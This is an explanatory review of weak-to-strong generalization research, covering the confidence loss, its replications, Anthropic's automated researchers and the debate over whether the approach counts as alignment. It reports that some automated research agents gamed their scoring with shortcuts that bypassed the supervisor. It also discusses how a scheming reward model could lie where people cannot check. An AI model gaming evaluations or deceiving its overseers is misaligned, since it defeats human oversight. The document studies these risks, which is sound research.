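The results are also described on two scales. PGR measures the share of an accuracy gap that the student recovers, while "GPT-3.5-level" compares the student with a smaller model. If a GPT-2-level supervisor scores 60% and GPT-4 finetuned on correct labels scores 90%, a PGR of 80% means the student scores 84%, which a much smaller model might reach with correct labels. So "nearly 80% of the gap" and "about one model generation short of GPT-4" can describe the same result, though the first sounds considerably better.

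The announcement's phrase "most of GPT‑4's capabilities" goes further than either, since the experiments behind it measured only accuracy on two-way questions.

### How readers understood the loss

The last commenter in the Alignment Forum thread compared the confidence loss to a human student who thinks "Ah yes, I know what you're doing" and rounds the teacher off to the nearest concept the student is confident in. The commenter wasn't sure how good a guide the comparison was.

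The formula does round, turning a probability of 0.7 into a 1. But it rounds individual answers, not concepts, and doesn't represent what the teacher is trying to do. The comparison holds only if confidence in many separate answers leads to one coherent rule. That is plausible, because a single network produces all the answers and can be consistently confident only if it has some rule that separates the examples cleanly.

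The confidence loss also risks overriding what a supervisor wants, because it can't distinguish a supervisor's mistakes from unusual preferences. The payment company's reviewer, for example, might reject any program that stores customer data abroad, even when the foreign servers are more secure. A student with a firm concept of secure code might treat her rule about location as a mistake and follow its own concept instead. The paper's benchmarks seldom test this, because in most of their questions the intended concept is also the familiar one.

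The question-and-answer post on LessWrong explains the loss more simply: it pushes the model to be more confident and reduces copying of the supervisor's mistakes. Both points are correct, but the first could mislead, because a student can become more confident without changing any answers, and losses that rewarded confidence alone did less well. The confidence loss also reduces the influence of each weak label, by three-quarters for the largest students.

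Outside the forums, sevdeawesome treated the loss as an example of a creative engineering fix in *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*, written during the AI Safety Camp research program. Sevdeawesome found the paper's empirical results "not groundbreaking" on their own, and more valuable for turning alignment into a problem that researchers could work on. Sevdeawesome also expected others to improve the numbers, and cited a paper on vision models that had already introduced its own loss, which also lets the student put its own predictions ahead of the supervisor's. According to the review, that loss beat OpenAI's results on images.

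The review's optimism about engineering is reasonable if the goal is higher scores. But the confidence loss raises scores by relying on the student's judgment, so each such improvement makes the result depend more on whether that judgment is sound.

### Replications on smaller models

EleutherAI also tested the loss in its replication with small open models, using a maximum weight of 0.5. It could fit only one example at a time, so it set the threshold to the median of the student's latest 32 predictions. The loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets.

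If the confidence loss made no difference, 16 or more wins would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But counting wins ignores their size. EleutherAI used two tests that account for size, which gave p-values of .135 and .079, both above the usual .05 cutoff. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the confidence loss had no effect. The difference between the count and the tests suggests that many of the improvements were small compared with some of the declines.

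EleutherAI also explained why it hadn't expected the loss to help much. Assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of model size, EleutherAI's student would correspond to a model with about one sixty-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In that part of OpenAI's chart, the loss makes little difference.

Three related ideas gave no convincing improvement either. One replaced the hardened predictions with the student's unrounded probabilities, which turns the second term into a penalty on uncertainty. Another trained the student only on examples it was still unsure about. The third used a trained student to relabel its own training data for a fresh copy of the same model, and did this twice. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly all the knowledge a model of this size has about these tasks.

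*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tested the loss on the openly available GPT-2 models, using a dataset about harmless responses, and found that it helped slightly. The experimenters gave the confidence term a weight of only 0.2 because their small batches made it unstable. This instability is to be expected, since the term depends on how the predictions divide within each batch.

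| Experiment | Largest weight on the student's own prediction | Effect compared with leaving the term out |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, largest student with smallest supervisor | 0.75 | Median PGR rises from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Burns and colleagues, smaller students | 0.5 | Slightly worse |
| EleutherAI, Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | Better on 16 of 21 datasets, but not statistically significant |
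| *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, GPT-2 models | 0.2 | Slightly better |

Both outside tests used small open models, with no student close to GPT-4's size, and found a small effect at best, so they neither confirm nor contradict the headline result, a large improvement on private models.

### Changing how the weak labels count

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* found a larger benefit from reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the prediction and the target in the loss. Students trained with it consistently beat students trained with ordinary cross-entropy, including when both also had the confidence term.

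The swap changes how much each weak label matters. Under reverse cross-entropy, each label pushes the student's probability with a strength equal to the logarithm of the supervisor's odds. A weak label of 0.55 pushes with a strength of about 0.2 and a label of 0.95 with about 2.9, nearly 15 times as much. The student therefore learns mostly from the labels the supervisor is sure about. This helps when a supervisor's confidence is a good sign of its accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that their supervisors were usually well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often they were right. But a human reviewer who is sure that a flawed program is safe would do more damage under this method.

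### Automated attempts to raise the score

The largest later effort was Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, who had also co-written the OpenAI paper. It used nine automated research agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to find better ways for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23.

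The humans tuned four methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, drawing answers from the strong model without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one. The confidence loss isn't among them, so the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 doesn't show how much better the agents' methods are than the loss. OpenAI's failure on ChatGPT preferences suggests the loss would have scored low on this dataset too, but that is a guess.

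The loss's main weakness is that it gives the student's predictions the same weight on every example, and several of the agents' methods address this. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example, using signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model's answer stays the same under different prompts. It then combines the two models' predictions using Bayes' rule.

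In the first worked case, the supervisor wrongly says no and the student gives yes a probability of 0.7. If the method estimates that the supervisor is right only 55% of the time on such examples, the combined probability of yes is about 0.66, and the student keeps its correct answer. In the second case, the supervisor correctly says yes and the student gives yes a probability of 0.4. If the method estimates that the supervisor is right 90% of the time on such examples, the combined probability is about 0.86, and the student switches to the correct answer. The confidence loss handled only the first case well. But without correct answers to check against, the method's reliability estimates come largely from the strong model's own predictions.

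Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation. EleutherAI had tried something similar and got worse results than with ordinary training. It used simple classifiers on the strong model's activations to find suspicious labels, then dropped the worst 10%. The models and datasets differed, and Anthropic's agents had far more opportunity to find a version that worked because they could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

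That freedom also encouraged cheating. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that noticed the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it without using the supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Although the agents couldn't see the correct labels, the score alone guided them toward shortcuts.

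To check whether the gains were real, the team applied two of the methods to tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that this second method relies heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, and those answers were much weaker on code. The confidence loss also depends on the student already being good at the task.

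A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about helpfulness, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial didn't test the best method. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the strong model's initial preferences between responses, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they failed to elicit those preferences properly, since they asked the model only for a single-letter choice and didn't let it reason first.

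## Is weak-to-strong generalization an alignment method, a test bed or capabilities research?

Researchers use "weak-to-strong generalization" for an effect, an experimental setup and a set of training methods, so people who disagree about whether it is an alignment technique are sometimes talking about different things. The effect, which OpenAI reported, is that a student can outperform its supervisor. Anthropic's automated agents invented training methods to strengthen that effect and scored them in a version of OpenAI's experimental setup.

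The ambiguity comes from the paper. In the abstract, Burns and colleagues use "weak-to-strong generalization" for the effect they observe, in which a strong model outperforms the weak model that supervised it. They call the general problem of overseeing a much smarter model "weak-to-strong learning" and present their experiments as a setup for studying it. But in Appendix G they list "weak-to-strong generalization techniques" alongside RLHF and scalable oversight as one of the ways to align the first automated researcher.

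### The three meanings in one example

Suppose a company pays crowd workers to compare pairs of programs and say which is safer to run. The workers can't follow the code, so they judge each program from a short summary and a demonstration. The company trains a reward model on their choices and plans to use it to train a coding assistant.

To build a test bed, the company would use programs that security experts have already checked. If the workers pick the safer program 60% of the time, and a reward model trained on the experts' answers does so 90% of the time, the company can judge any way of supervising the model by where its score falls between the two, whether it changes the workers, the labels or the training.

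The company sees the effect when it trains a reward model on the workers' choices and does nothing else. If the model scores 66%, it has outperformed its supervisors, with a PGR of 20%. This finding covers one model, one group of workers and one set of programs. It may also hold for programs the experts can't check, but the test doesn't show that.

A technique is something the company does to increase the effect, such as adding the confidence loss. If that raises the score to 72%, the PGR doubles to 40%.

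To compare different kinds of method fairly, the company has to measure PGR from the unaided workers' accuracy every time. Suppose AI-written critiques raise the workers' own accuracy to 72%, and a reward model trained on their improved choices reaches 75%. The PGR is 50% when measured from the unaided workers but only 17% when measured from the aided ones. The lower figure makes the method look worse than plain training, even though its reward model is 9 points more accurate than the one plain training produces.

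### Stronger supervision or better generalization

Ansh mainly uses "weak-to-strong generalization" to mean a technique. His December 2023 post starts from the fact that supervised learning normally relies on a labeler more capable than the model. That will stop being true once models surpass people, and he sees two "orthogonal" responses.

Scalable oversight strengthens the supervisor until it can again judge the model's work. It often uses the AI system itself, for example by having it argue against a copy of itself, in the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For the crowd workers, a second copy of the coding assistant might point out that a program sends customer data to an unknown server. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the workers as they are and tries to make the reward model learn to judge programs correctly from their flawed choices.

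Ansh thinks researchers should treat these as a single research direction, mix them freely, and compare any method of one kind with baselines of the other. He gives two examples of mixing them:

- A rater compares two responses after asking the model to critique both, and also records how confident they are. The developers train a reward model only on the confident comparisons, or on all of them with an extra loss that rewards confident predictions.
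- A person splits a task into parts and hands them to copies of a language model. A stronger model learns to imitate this whole team, and the developers add noise to the labels so that it learns something more robust than how to simulate the team.

The evidence for the second example is weak, since adding noise to the weak labels didn't make OpenAI's students more accurate.

Ansh also gave a practical reason why the two lines of work had stayed separate. Scalable oversight research needs a weak model that can at least follow basic instructions, while generalization research is most interesting when the gap between the models is large. In 2023, a GPT-2-level supervisor was far too weak to use a critique. By 2026 this was less of an obstacle, and Anthropic's researchers could try using critiques to help a supervisor with only half a billion parameters.

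### Testing both kinds of method

If both kinds of method address the same problem, researchers can evaluate them the same way. Ansh proposes separate tests for models that are scheming (secretly working against their developers) and models that aren't.

For models that aren't scheming, he recommends "sandwiching", in which experimenters choose a subject where they have the correct answers, then try to get the best performance they can without using them. A small model can stand in for the human, as in OpenAI's experiments. Burns and colleagues had also noted the resemblance to sandwiching, and said researchers could use their setup to compare scalable oversight with methods based on generalization.

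One way to test a training method for models that might be scheming is to have one team modify copies of the model so that they try to defeat the method, while a second team has to show that it still works on those copies. Ansh thinks this test is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong techniques. Some of them read the model's internal workings, so the first team must be allowed to reshape those, which a real scheming model probably couldn't do to the same extent. The test also doesn't take into account knowledge of how training shapes a model's behavior, which is what weak-to-strong research is trying to gain. He finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that these techniques work on scheming models, though he doesn't consider this a fatal problem.

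A commenter on his post was more pessimistic. They expected that some scalable oversight techniques would look good in such a test, but that no weak-to-strong technique could. The crowd-worker example makes this plausible. A scheming reward model could judge simple programs honestly and lie about the ones the workers can't follow, and the confidence loss would reinforce its lies. A critique at least gives a worker something to check, although a scheming critic could leave out the worst flaw.

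Ansh also suggests a way for developers to rely less on weak labels. He points out that some subjects may be easier to evaluate only because people have worked on them for longer. For example, designing secure cryptography might be as hard as making advanced AI safe, but experts can judge cryptography far better. Developers could train a model on cryptography with strong supervision and hope that its good behavior carries over to AI safety research, whereas people usually picture models generalizing from easy tasks to hard ones.

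For the company, this would mean training the reward model on difficult cryptographic code that experts have verified, instead of on crowd workers' guesses. The reward model would then have to generalize across subjects instead of across levels of difficulty. Ansh's intuition is that this is easier, though he expects people to need both eventually. He limits the claim to neighboring fields, since he thinks generalizing from cryptography to population ethics would probably be harder. A scheming model could also notice which subject it was working on and behave well only where experts could check. In a March 2024 review of the field, sevdeawesome wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of transfer between subjects.

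### Leike's combinations

Jan Leike takes a similar view in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He says either approach alone could align superhuman models if it worked perfectly, but he expects developers to use both in practice. He lists eight ways to combine them.

| Combination | What developers would do |
|---|---|
| Assisted ratings, then weak-to-strong training | People compare responses with AI help. The strongest model learns from their choices to be a reward model, which developers use to train agents. |
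| Debate, then weak-to-strong training | People judge debates between AIs, and the strongest model learns to extend their judgments to new debates. |
| Splitting tasks | Developers divide a task until it can't be divided further, then supervise the pieces with a reward model trained on weak labels. |
| Weak-to-strong training first | Developers train an assistant directly on human examples or ratings, using weak-to-strong methods, then use it to help people supervise. |
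| Scalable oversight first | The same two steps in the opposite order. |
| Division of labor | Developers use scalable oversight where it works, and rely on generalization where checking is no easier than doing, where conditions change after release, or where labels are very scarce. |
| Weak-to-strong training as the check | Developers train the model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a reward model trained on human labels. |
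| Scalable oversight as the check | Developers train the model with a weak-to-strong reward model, then see whether people with AI help can find problems in its behavior. |

In the last two rows, one approach checks the other, so a failure goes undetected only if both miss it. This also partly answers Leike's worry about the "leap of faith" developers make when nobody has correct answers. He expects a superhuman model to notice that leap, which makes it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". Developers depend less on the leap if they use weak-to-strong training only to check a model they trained in another way.

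Many of the combinations need a strong reward model trained on weak labels, so they depend on how robust that model is when an assistant is trained against it. Leike says his team had not yet studied this.

Leike also gives rough numbers, which suggest that weak-to-strong training could be useful even if it contributed fairly little. He wants to align models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model, a target he calls a rough educated guess. Even if naive weak-to-strong training covered only a factor of 10, he thinks people's ability to judge work they couldn't produce should add at least another factor of 10 to 100. Scalable oversight and other methods would then have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100. In OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, the gap between what contractors could write and what they could judge was a factor of roughly 100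 to 1,000. He also warns that a model's skills never line up neatly with a person's.

### A type error?

In January 2025, an Alignment Forum member questioned whether it made sense to combine the two at all. The argument began with the paper's own motivation, the problem of humans supervising superhuman models. Published definitions of scalable oversight describe nearly the same problem. The post quotes four of them:

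- ensuring safe behavior with limited access to the true objective
- training an AI agent with sparse human feedback
- supervising models reliably even after they reach broadly human-level performance
- judging whether an AI's action is good, even if the AI is very smart

On this reading, scalable oversight is the problem, and OpenAI's experiment is a model of it that researchers can use to develop solutions. The questioner said Ansh and Leike make something like a type error when they treat the two as different kinds of solution.

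The definitions also overlap. A training method that makes a model generalize correctly from flawed labels ensures good behavior with limited access to the true objective, so it counts as scalable oversight under the first definition. Ansh's narrower definition, which covers only attempts to strengthen the supervision signal, seems to exclude such methods. But the questioner noted that this is uncertain, because a method might work by generating better labels for the student, which would strengthen the signal.

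The boundary between improving generalization and improving supervision is blurry in OpenAI's own methods. The confidence loss is clearly a generalization method, because it changes how the student learns from the supervisor's labels without changing the labels. Bootstrapping is harder to classify, because the final student learns from a better supervisor than the original one.

The questioner also objected that Appendix G treats weak-to-strong generalization as a technique without saying what such a technique would look like. That is a fair criticism of the sentence quoted in the post, but the paper's main text describes several concrete techniques. The objection is stronger against Leike's list, where "our best W2SG technique" often refers to a technique that has yet to be specified. The questioner wrote that in such proposals the term sometimes seems to mean only the hope that a powerful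 model will generalize well from imperfect labels.

The post's last question was why anyone would use a weak model's labels if the strong model isn't deceptive and could supply its own. One reason, in the case of the company's reward model, is that a pretrained model may have learned standards for speed, style and security, and someone has to specify which one matters. Weak labels can do that, but a written instruction might too, and OpenAI's chess results show that weak labels can make a model worse.

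In his answer, Charlie Steiner uses "weak-to-strong generalization" for both a research area within scalable oversight and the phenomenon it studies, in which a stronger student learns what a weaker teacher is "trying" to demonstrate. Researchers in this area usually make only small changes to ordinary supervised learning. He doesn't call it an alignment technique because he thinks a technique should be more specific. If someone specified how people would give demonstrations and how the AI would use them, the result could be an alignment technique that uses the phenomenon.

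He also thought the goal should still be to have humans as the weak teachers. Developers might benefit from having a weaker AI they trust generate extra training data, but he didn't want that to be the whole plan. This partly answers the last question, since in his version the small model mostly stands in for people.

His answer is close to that of Burns, who introduced the work as "a new research direction for solving alignment" in a talk just before the paper came out. It also fits the crowd-worker example. The company can't apply "weak-to-strong generalization" to its reward model, but it can apply the confidence loss and test whether the effect gets larger.

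According to another forum post, *W2SG Introduction*, researchers began to think of weak-to-strong generalization as "yet another scalable alignment technique" once they had an analogous setup for experiments. OpenAI's paper had used the word "techniques" from the beginning, so the shift was more in emphasis than in meaning. The post also classes the field as a special case of weakly supervised learning, an older area of machine learning about training on unreliable labels. Burns and colleagues say the same of weak-to-strong learning.

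### Is it only capabilities research?

Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks, while alignment research tries to make them do what people intend. The November 2025 essay first describes weak-to-strong generalization as an approach to both. Near the end, the essayist says they understand why someone might look at the work and "see only capabilities".

The essay doesn't develop the charge, but there is a good case for it. The paper's subtitle is about eliciting strong capabilities, and most of its tasks are ordinary benchmarks. Burns and colleagues say one advantage of their setup is that it could be useful today. In an appendix, they give the example of training GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision, which would make the process simpler and cheaper. They add that if their findings never helped with current models, that would be evidence they were on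 the wrong track. A company that cared nothing about safety could use the same methods to save money on expert labels.

The authors also warn that alignment research often goes wrong by favoring usefulness today over resemblance to the future problem, so they treat usefulness as a check on the research, not as its purpose.

The essayist replies that weak-to-strong generalization is particularly relevant where good labels are missing, as they clearly are for human values. They don't claim that progress would solve alignment, or that people should think about alignment in these terms. Only a solution strong enough to always generalize correctly would solve alignment, and it would also bring superintelligence.

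The reply explains why alignment researchers should care, but it doesn't fully answer the charge, because many tasks that have little to do with values also lack good labels. The crowd workers could just as well be choosing the program that will earn the most money over ten years. Nobody knows the correct answer to that either, and a method that handled it well would ordinarily count as capabilities research.

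The subject of the labels seems to be a better test of whether the work is alignment or capabilities research. If workers judge whether a program hides something from its user, a better reward model helps people keep control of their AI systems. A better reward model trained on judgments of future profits mostly helps the company make money, though the training method may be identical. Appendix G names alignment targets such as honesty and code security, but the main experiments largely measured other things.

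The method may still help alignment more than it helps capabilities. Developers who want better mathematics or faster code can often check results automatically and train on them, so they need weak labels less. There is no such automatic test for whether an answer matches what a person wanted.

The results so far are least encouraging on ChatGPT preferences, the task in the paper that comes closest to human values and matters most to the essayist's argument. sevdeawesome listed the generalization of goals and values as something researchers wanted but had not yet shown.

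### How papers of 2025 and 2026 use the term

Later writers use "weak-to-strong generalization" in different ways. Theoretical papers, such as *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, mostly use it for the effect, which they try to explain. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses it in the name of a training method. EleutherAI distinguishes the effect from methods that might increase it, and says such methods could also improve scalable oversight. This fits the broad definitions in the January 2025 post.

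*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists weak-to-strong generalization as a research agenda, with the equivalent of 2 to 20 people working on it full time. The agenda includes papers such as *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. This grouping nearly treats scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as one direction, as Ansh had asked researchers to do.

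Anthropic gave its automated researchers an open research problem it called "weak-to-strong supervision". *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, explains the problem as seeing whether "a dumber thing can effectively supervise a larger thing" on a hard task. This is the test-bed meaning, and the experiment was designed accordingly. Anthropic built three sets of questions with two possible answers, on chat preferences, checking mathematics and checking code, and scored every method by performance gap recovered (PGR).

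Each set also has a second test drawn from different sources than the training data. For chat preferences, the agents trained models on two collections of rated responses, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and Anthropic tested them on two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. A method that only suits the quirks of one collection should do worse on the others. This is a modest version of the transfer between subjects that Ansh hoped for. The crowd-worker company would need transfer over a much larger gap, from programs its experts can check to programs that nobody can.

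## How far the authors answered their critics

The paper's twelve authors answered questions about it mainly in talks, and hardly at all on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Their fullest answers came in February 2024, when Burns and Izmailov presented the work to the OpenAI Forum, the company's online community. Nobody in the session mentioned either site, but several questions were close to objections readers had raised there.

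### The public record

| Date | What the authors did | Questions they answered in public |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Took feedback on drafts from 25 people | None |
| Publication week, December 2023 | Collin Burns previewed the paper in a talk to researchers | Three from the audience |
| December 2023 | Leo Gao posted the paper on the Alignment Forum | One line in reply to one comment, if an author wrote it |
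| After publication | Jan Leike wrote his essay on combining the approach with scalable oversight | None |
| February 2024 | Burns and Pavel Izmailov presented the paper to the OpenAI Forum | Several, from the host and four audience members |
| July 2024 | Presented the paper as a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning | None on the conference's page |
| By November 2025 | One author told an essayist why they weren't working on the method | None, since the remark was private |
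| 2026 | Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote Anthropic's study of automated researchers | None |

Five of the 25 people who gave feedback on drafts of the paper were forum regulars. Two of them, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, co-wrote the December post on measurement tampering, so some of the most detailed discussion by people who knew the paper well took place outside the threads about it.

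The one-line reply in Gao's thread recommended Appendix G to the commenter who had questioned the analogy with superhuman AI. It is unclear from the wording whether the writer had worked on the paper. If so, the authors answered one comment in that thread, by pointing to a part of the paper the commenter may not have read. Nobody else in the December threads wrote as one of the authors.

### Labels from people who can't judge

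In the long objection, the commenter asked why anyone would train a model on choices that people make more or less at random. Logan Kilpatrick, who hosted the February session, asked a related question about why RLHF wouldn't be good enough for superintelligence. Burns asked listeners to imagine that they knew nothing about coding and had to give a thumbs up or down to a program that seemed to work. He said it wasn't clear what they should do. The commenter had described the same situation, and Burns didn't claim that such a vote would be useful.

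He added that OpenAI already needs people who understand programming to rate its models' code. That suggests reliable labels will run out gradually, as fewer people are qualified to give them. The commenter's scenario of people pressing buttons at random would come at the end of this process, and developers would probably anticipate it.

Grant, an audience member, expected that people would eventually reach a limit beyond which they could not give a stronger model more useful feedback. He worried that developers would accept diminishing returns while each larger model had more places to hide dangerous code. Izmailov partly disagreed. He thought pretraining should already have given the strong model a good notion of harm or safe code, so people would only need to elicit it. He accepted that human feedback might leave some things unclear, such as what counts as a harmful action, but hoped that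 some concepts were crisp enough to elicit with flawed labels or with labels on easier examples only.

Later in the session, Burns suggested focusing on cases that are clearly dangerous or clearly safe. Both speakers were essentially describing the plan in Leike's essay. The paper's easy-to-hard experiments gave that plan mixed support.

Burns also said that a model trained this way could serve as a reward model, to train an assistant to behave well, and as a safety classifier, to catch unsafe behavior after release, including behavior too complicated for people to follow. The classifier is probably easier to get right, because developers wouldn't train the assistant against it and so wouldn't teach the assistant to exploit its mistakes.

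### Who the weak supervisor is meant to be

Some readers thought the plan was to use a chain of models, with a small, well-behaved model passing its good behavior on to a larger one. An audience member named Alan also thought this, and asked how alignment would transfer from one model to the next.

Burns corrected him, saying that he usually thinks of the weak supervisor as a group of humans. Developers could use a weak model instead, but Burns guessed that humans would do better. He described the task as communicating the desired behavior to a stronger model, not transferring a property between models. Eleven months later, in January 2025, an Alignment Forum member asked why anyone would use a weak model's labels, a question Burns had already partly answered. Charlie Steiner replied that the goal should still be to have humans as the teachers, which matches Burns's view.

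The correction makes the long objection more pressing, however, and Burns didn't say how a strong model would tell people's wishes from their mistakes.

Alan had also raised the concern that the auxiliary confidence loss encourages the stronger model to put its own intuition ahead of its supervisor's labels. After answering the part about weak models, Burns said he had two more points and asked for a reminder of the other questions. Alan repeated only the one about which tasks to try, so his concern about the loss went unanswered.

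Izmailov had touched on it during the presentation, saying that the supervisor shouldn't overwrite the strong model's answer when that model already has a good idea of the task. That argument depends on the strong model having a good idea, and he gave some evidence that it sometimes doesn't. The loss gave negative results on about two or three of the 22 language datasets, mostly ones where larger models didn't steadily improve even on correct labels.

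In his December talk, Burns had said that the loss brought large improvements on about three-quarters of the tasks, which would be 16 or 17 of them. Going by both talks, the loss seems to have helped on most datasets, hurt on a few and made little difference on the rest. A developer without correct answers for a new task would have trouble telling which group it belonged to.

### Prompting and familiar knowledge

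A LessWrong commenter suspected that the strong model already knew most of the answers, and that a short prompt might recover much of the gap. Before the paper was out, someone at Burns's talk made a similar point, asking whether the result was only "a phenomenon of bad optimization" and whether a training step size of zero, which leaves the model unchanged, would do better.

Burns took this as a question about zero-shot prompting, and replied that such prompting was competitive only for the very largest models. He said he had strong reasons to expect prompting to break down in the future but no time to explain them, and offered to discuss the subject in office hours. One reason may have been the paper's untested conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning.

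Two months later, Izmailov largely agreed with the commenter's description. He called the experiments a "toyish" version of the plan that used tasks the model already represented well after pretraining. He said the very poor labels from a small model were enough to bring out much of the performance the large model could reach "if it kind of tried its best". Nobody in the session asked the harder question of whether the method also works for latent knowledge.

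Burns came closest to answering the objection about pretraining leakage. He said he found it useful to frame the aim as making the model honest. If a model is actively lying, it should know that it is, and developers only have to get it to say so. That knowledge can't have leaked from pretraining text, because no one has written about that particular lie. But the paper's language tasks don't test this case, since the models weren't lying to anyone.

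The long objection also included the claim that all these methods would be equally useless on a model that was deceiving its developers. Burns was more hopeful, but his answer establishes only that such a model would have the knowledge. It doesn't explain why the model would reveal it during training.

### Copied mistakes and more data

Another LessWrong commenter complained that machine-learning abstracts tend to mislead readers about the experiments, and thought OpenAI's figures showed that copying was the main obstacle to better results. The abstract doesn't mention copying. The authors were more open about it in person, when Izmailov told the February audience that students were inheriting some of their supervisors' mistakes and biases, and that the team hadn't expected larger students to copy less.

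Ethan, who worked on open-source language models at NVIDIA, asked what would happen if the weak supervisor labeled much more data, and whether PGR could exceed 100%. Izmailov replied that more data can lower PGR. He reasoned that a large network contains a smaller one as a subset, so with unlimited data and perfect training it could find that subset and reproduce the supervisor exactly.

The November 2025 essay later approached the same limit through Bayesian reasoning. Izmailov's argument, which starts from the structure of the network, shows that an exact copy is possible in principle, but not that a real training run would find it.

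Izmailov said that a PGR above 100% should only result from random noise, because the strong ceiling is meant to be the best possible performance. He noted an exception that the team hadn't studied, in which the ceiling model trains on only 1% of the data and the student on far more weak labels. Suppose a company has 500 expert labels and 50,000 from ordinary reviewers. If the reviewers score 70%, a model trained on the expert labels 80%, and a student trained on the reviewers' labels 82%, the student's PGR is 120%, but only because the company had too few expert labels to reach the real ceiling. This case matters in practice because many companies have a few good labels and many poor ones.

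Ethan also suggested training weak models on different data, so that they would make different mistakes and their agreement would be stronger evidence that they were right. Izmailov answered that the models are already alike because they had similar pretraining, and that the supervisor and student in the experiments train on different parts of each dataset. He didn't address whether several different supervisors would catch one another's errors, an idea that is promising given later results from Goel and colleagues.

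### How anyone would know it had worked

An audience member at the December talk asked how developers would know that a model had generalized as its human labelers intended without correct answers to test it on. A LessWrong commenter asked a similar question about hard philosophical problems.

Burns agreed that there was no obvious answer, but he suspected that developers could estimate the quality of generalization without labels by measuring how clearly the training determines the right generalization. Developers have some reason to trust a generalization if it is the only one that fits everything they have told the model, but they probably shouldn't trust it if several fit and lead to very different predictions.

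Developers could try this by training ten copies of a model on the same labels, with different random settings, and comparing their verdicts on new programs. Wide disagreement would indicate that the labels hadn't settled the question and that some copies had generalized badly. Agreement would be weaker evidence and wouldn't prove that any copy had generalized well, because all ten could have learned to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

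In February, Burns again listed how to establish trust without reliable labels as an open problem. When an audience member named Declan asked about scalable oversight and expert-written test questions, Burns called scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization complementary ways of solving the same problem. If generalization took developers two-thirds of the way, he said, scalable oversight might cover the last third or validate the results.

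In January 2025, an Alignment Forum member called this division something like a type error. None of the authors addressed that criticism in the thread.

### Points the authors didn't take up

The long objection had proposed plain instructions as a baseline, but the authors' talks didn't include that comparison. In February, Burns mentioned eliciting instruction following by training a model to judge whether a behavior follows an instruction. That leaves open whether a model tuned on ordinary instructions would do as well without weak labels.

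Neither talk addressed whether the reward-modeling experiment separated bad values from poor understanding. Izmailov said the team was still looking for a satisfying method for reward models, and Burns said they had some ideas about the cause but didn't really understand it. Neither talk mentioned the proposal that a student should design its own test cases for the supervisor.

Burns named limits that forum readers hadn't emphasized. Most of the experiments used classification tasks, and the models had to answer in a single pass, without reasoning in writing first. Burns also asked whether it would matter much if people mislabeled 1% of examples, and said this was still not well understood.

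The February session ended before the speakers had answered every question. Kilpatrick offered to pass the rest on to them and hoped to have both speakers back in about six months with more research.

### The end of the team

By the time of the session, Izmailov, one of the two speakers, had moved within OpenAI from the Superalignment team to research on reasoning, according to the page announcing it, OpenAI's *Virtual Event* (2024).

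In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had fired Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner disputed this in an interview that June, saying he had removed sensitive details from a safety document before asking outside researchers to comment on it.

Ilya Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, left in mid-May. Bloomberg reported days later that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was spreading its work across other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

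Leike moved to Anthropic, where Kirchner later worked with him on the 2026 study. Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Gao, who had posted the paper on the Alignment Forum, stayed at OpenAI and kept publishing research on the inner workings of neural networks.

Burns and colleagues still presented the paper at a machine-learning conference in July, two months after the team disbanded. The conference chose it for an oral presentation and listed all twelve authors.

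### Did the authors reply less because the team dissolved?

The dates give little support to this explanation. Both question sessions took place between December 2023 and February 2024, so the authors' recorded public answers stopped almost three months before the dissolution. Even while the team was intact, the December forum threads drew only one reply that might have come from an author.

The dissolution could still have affected the later discussions. By January 2025 there was no Superalignment team to defend the paper or Leike's list of combinations, and only Steiner answered the question about them. The team was also gone when the November 2025 essay appeared. But these are only two threads, and the authors had written little in the earlier ones, when defending the paper was still part of their work.

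There are several other possible reasons for the silence, and they could all be true at once.

- The authors had few comments to answer. The two December threads contained at least seven comments, and two of those were readers replying to other readers.
- The paper had already admitted some of the problems. The commenter who raised leakage wrote that they knew the authors "flag it in the paper", and the paper also discusses imitation at length.
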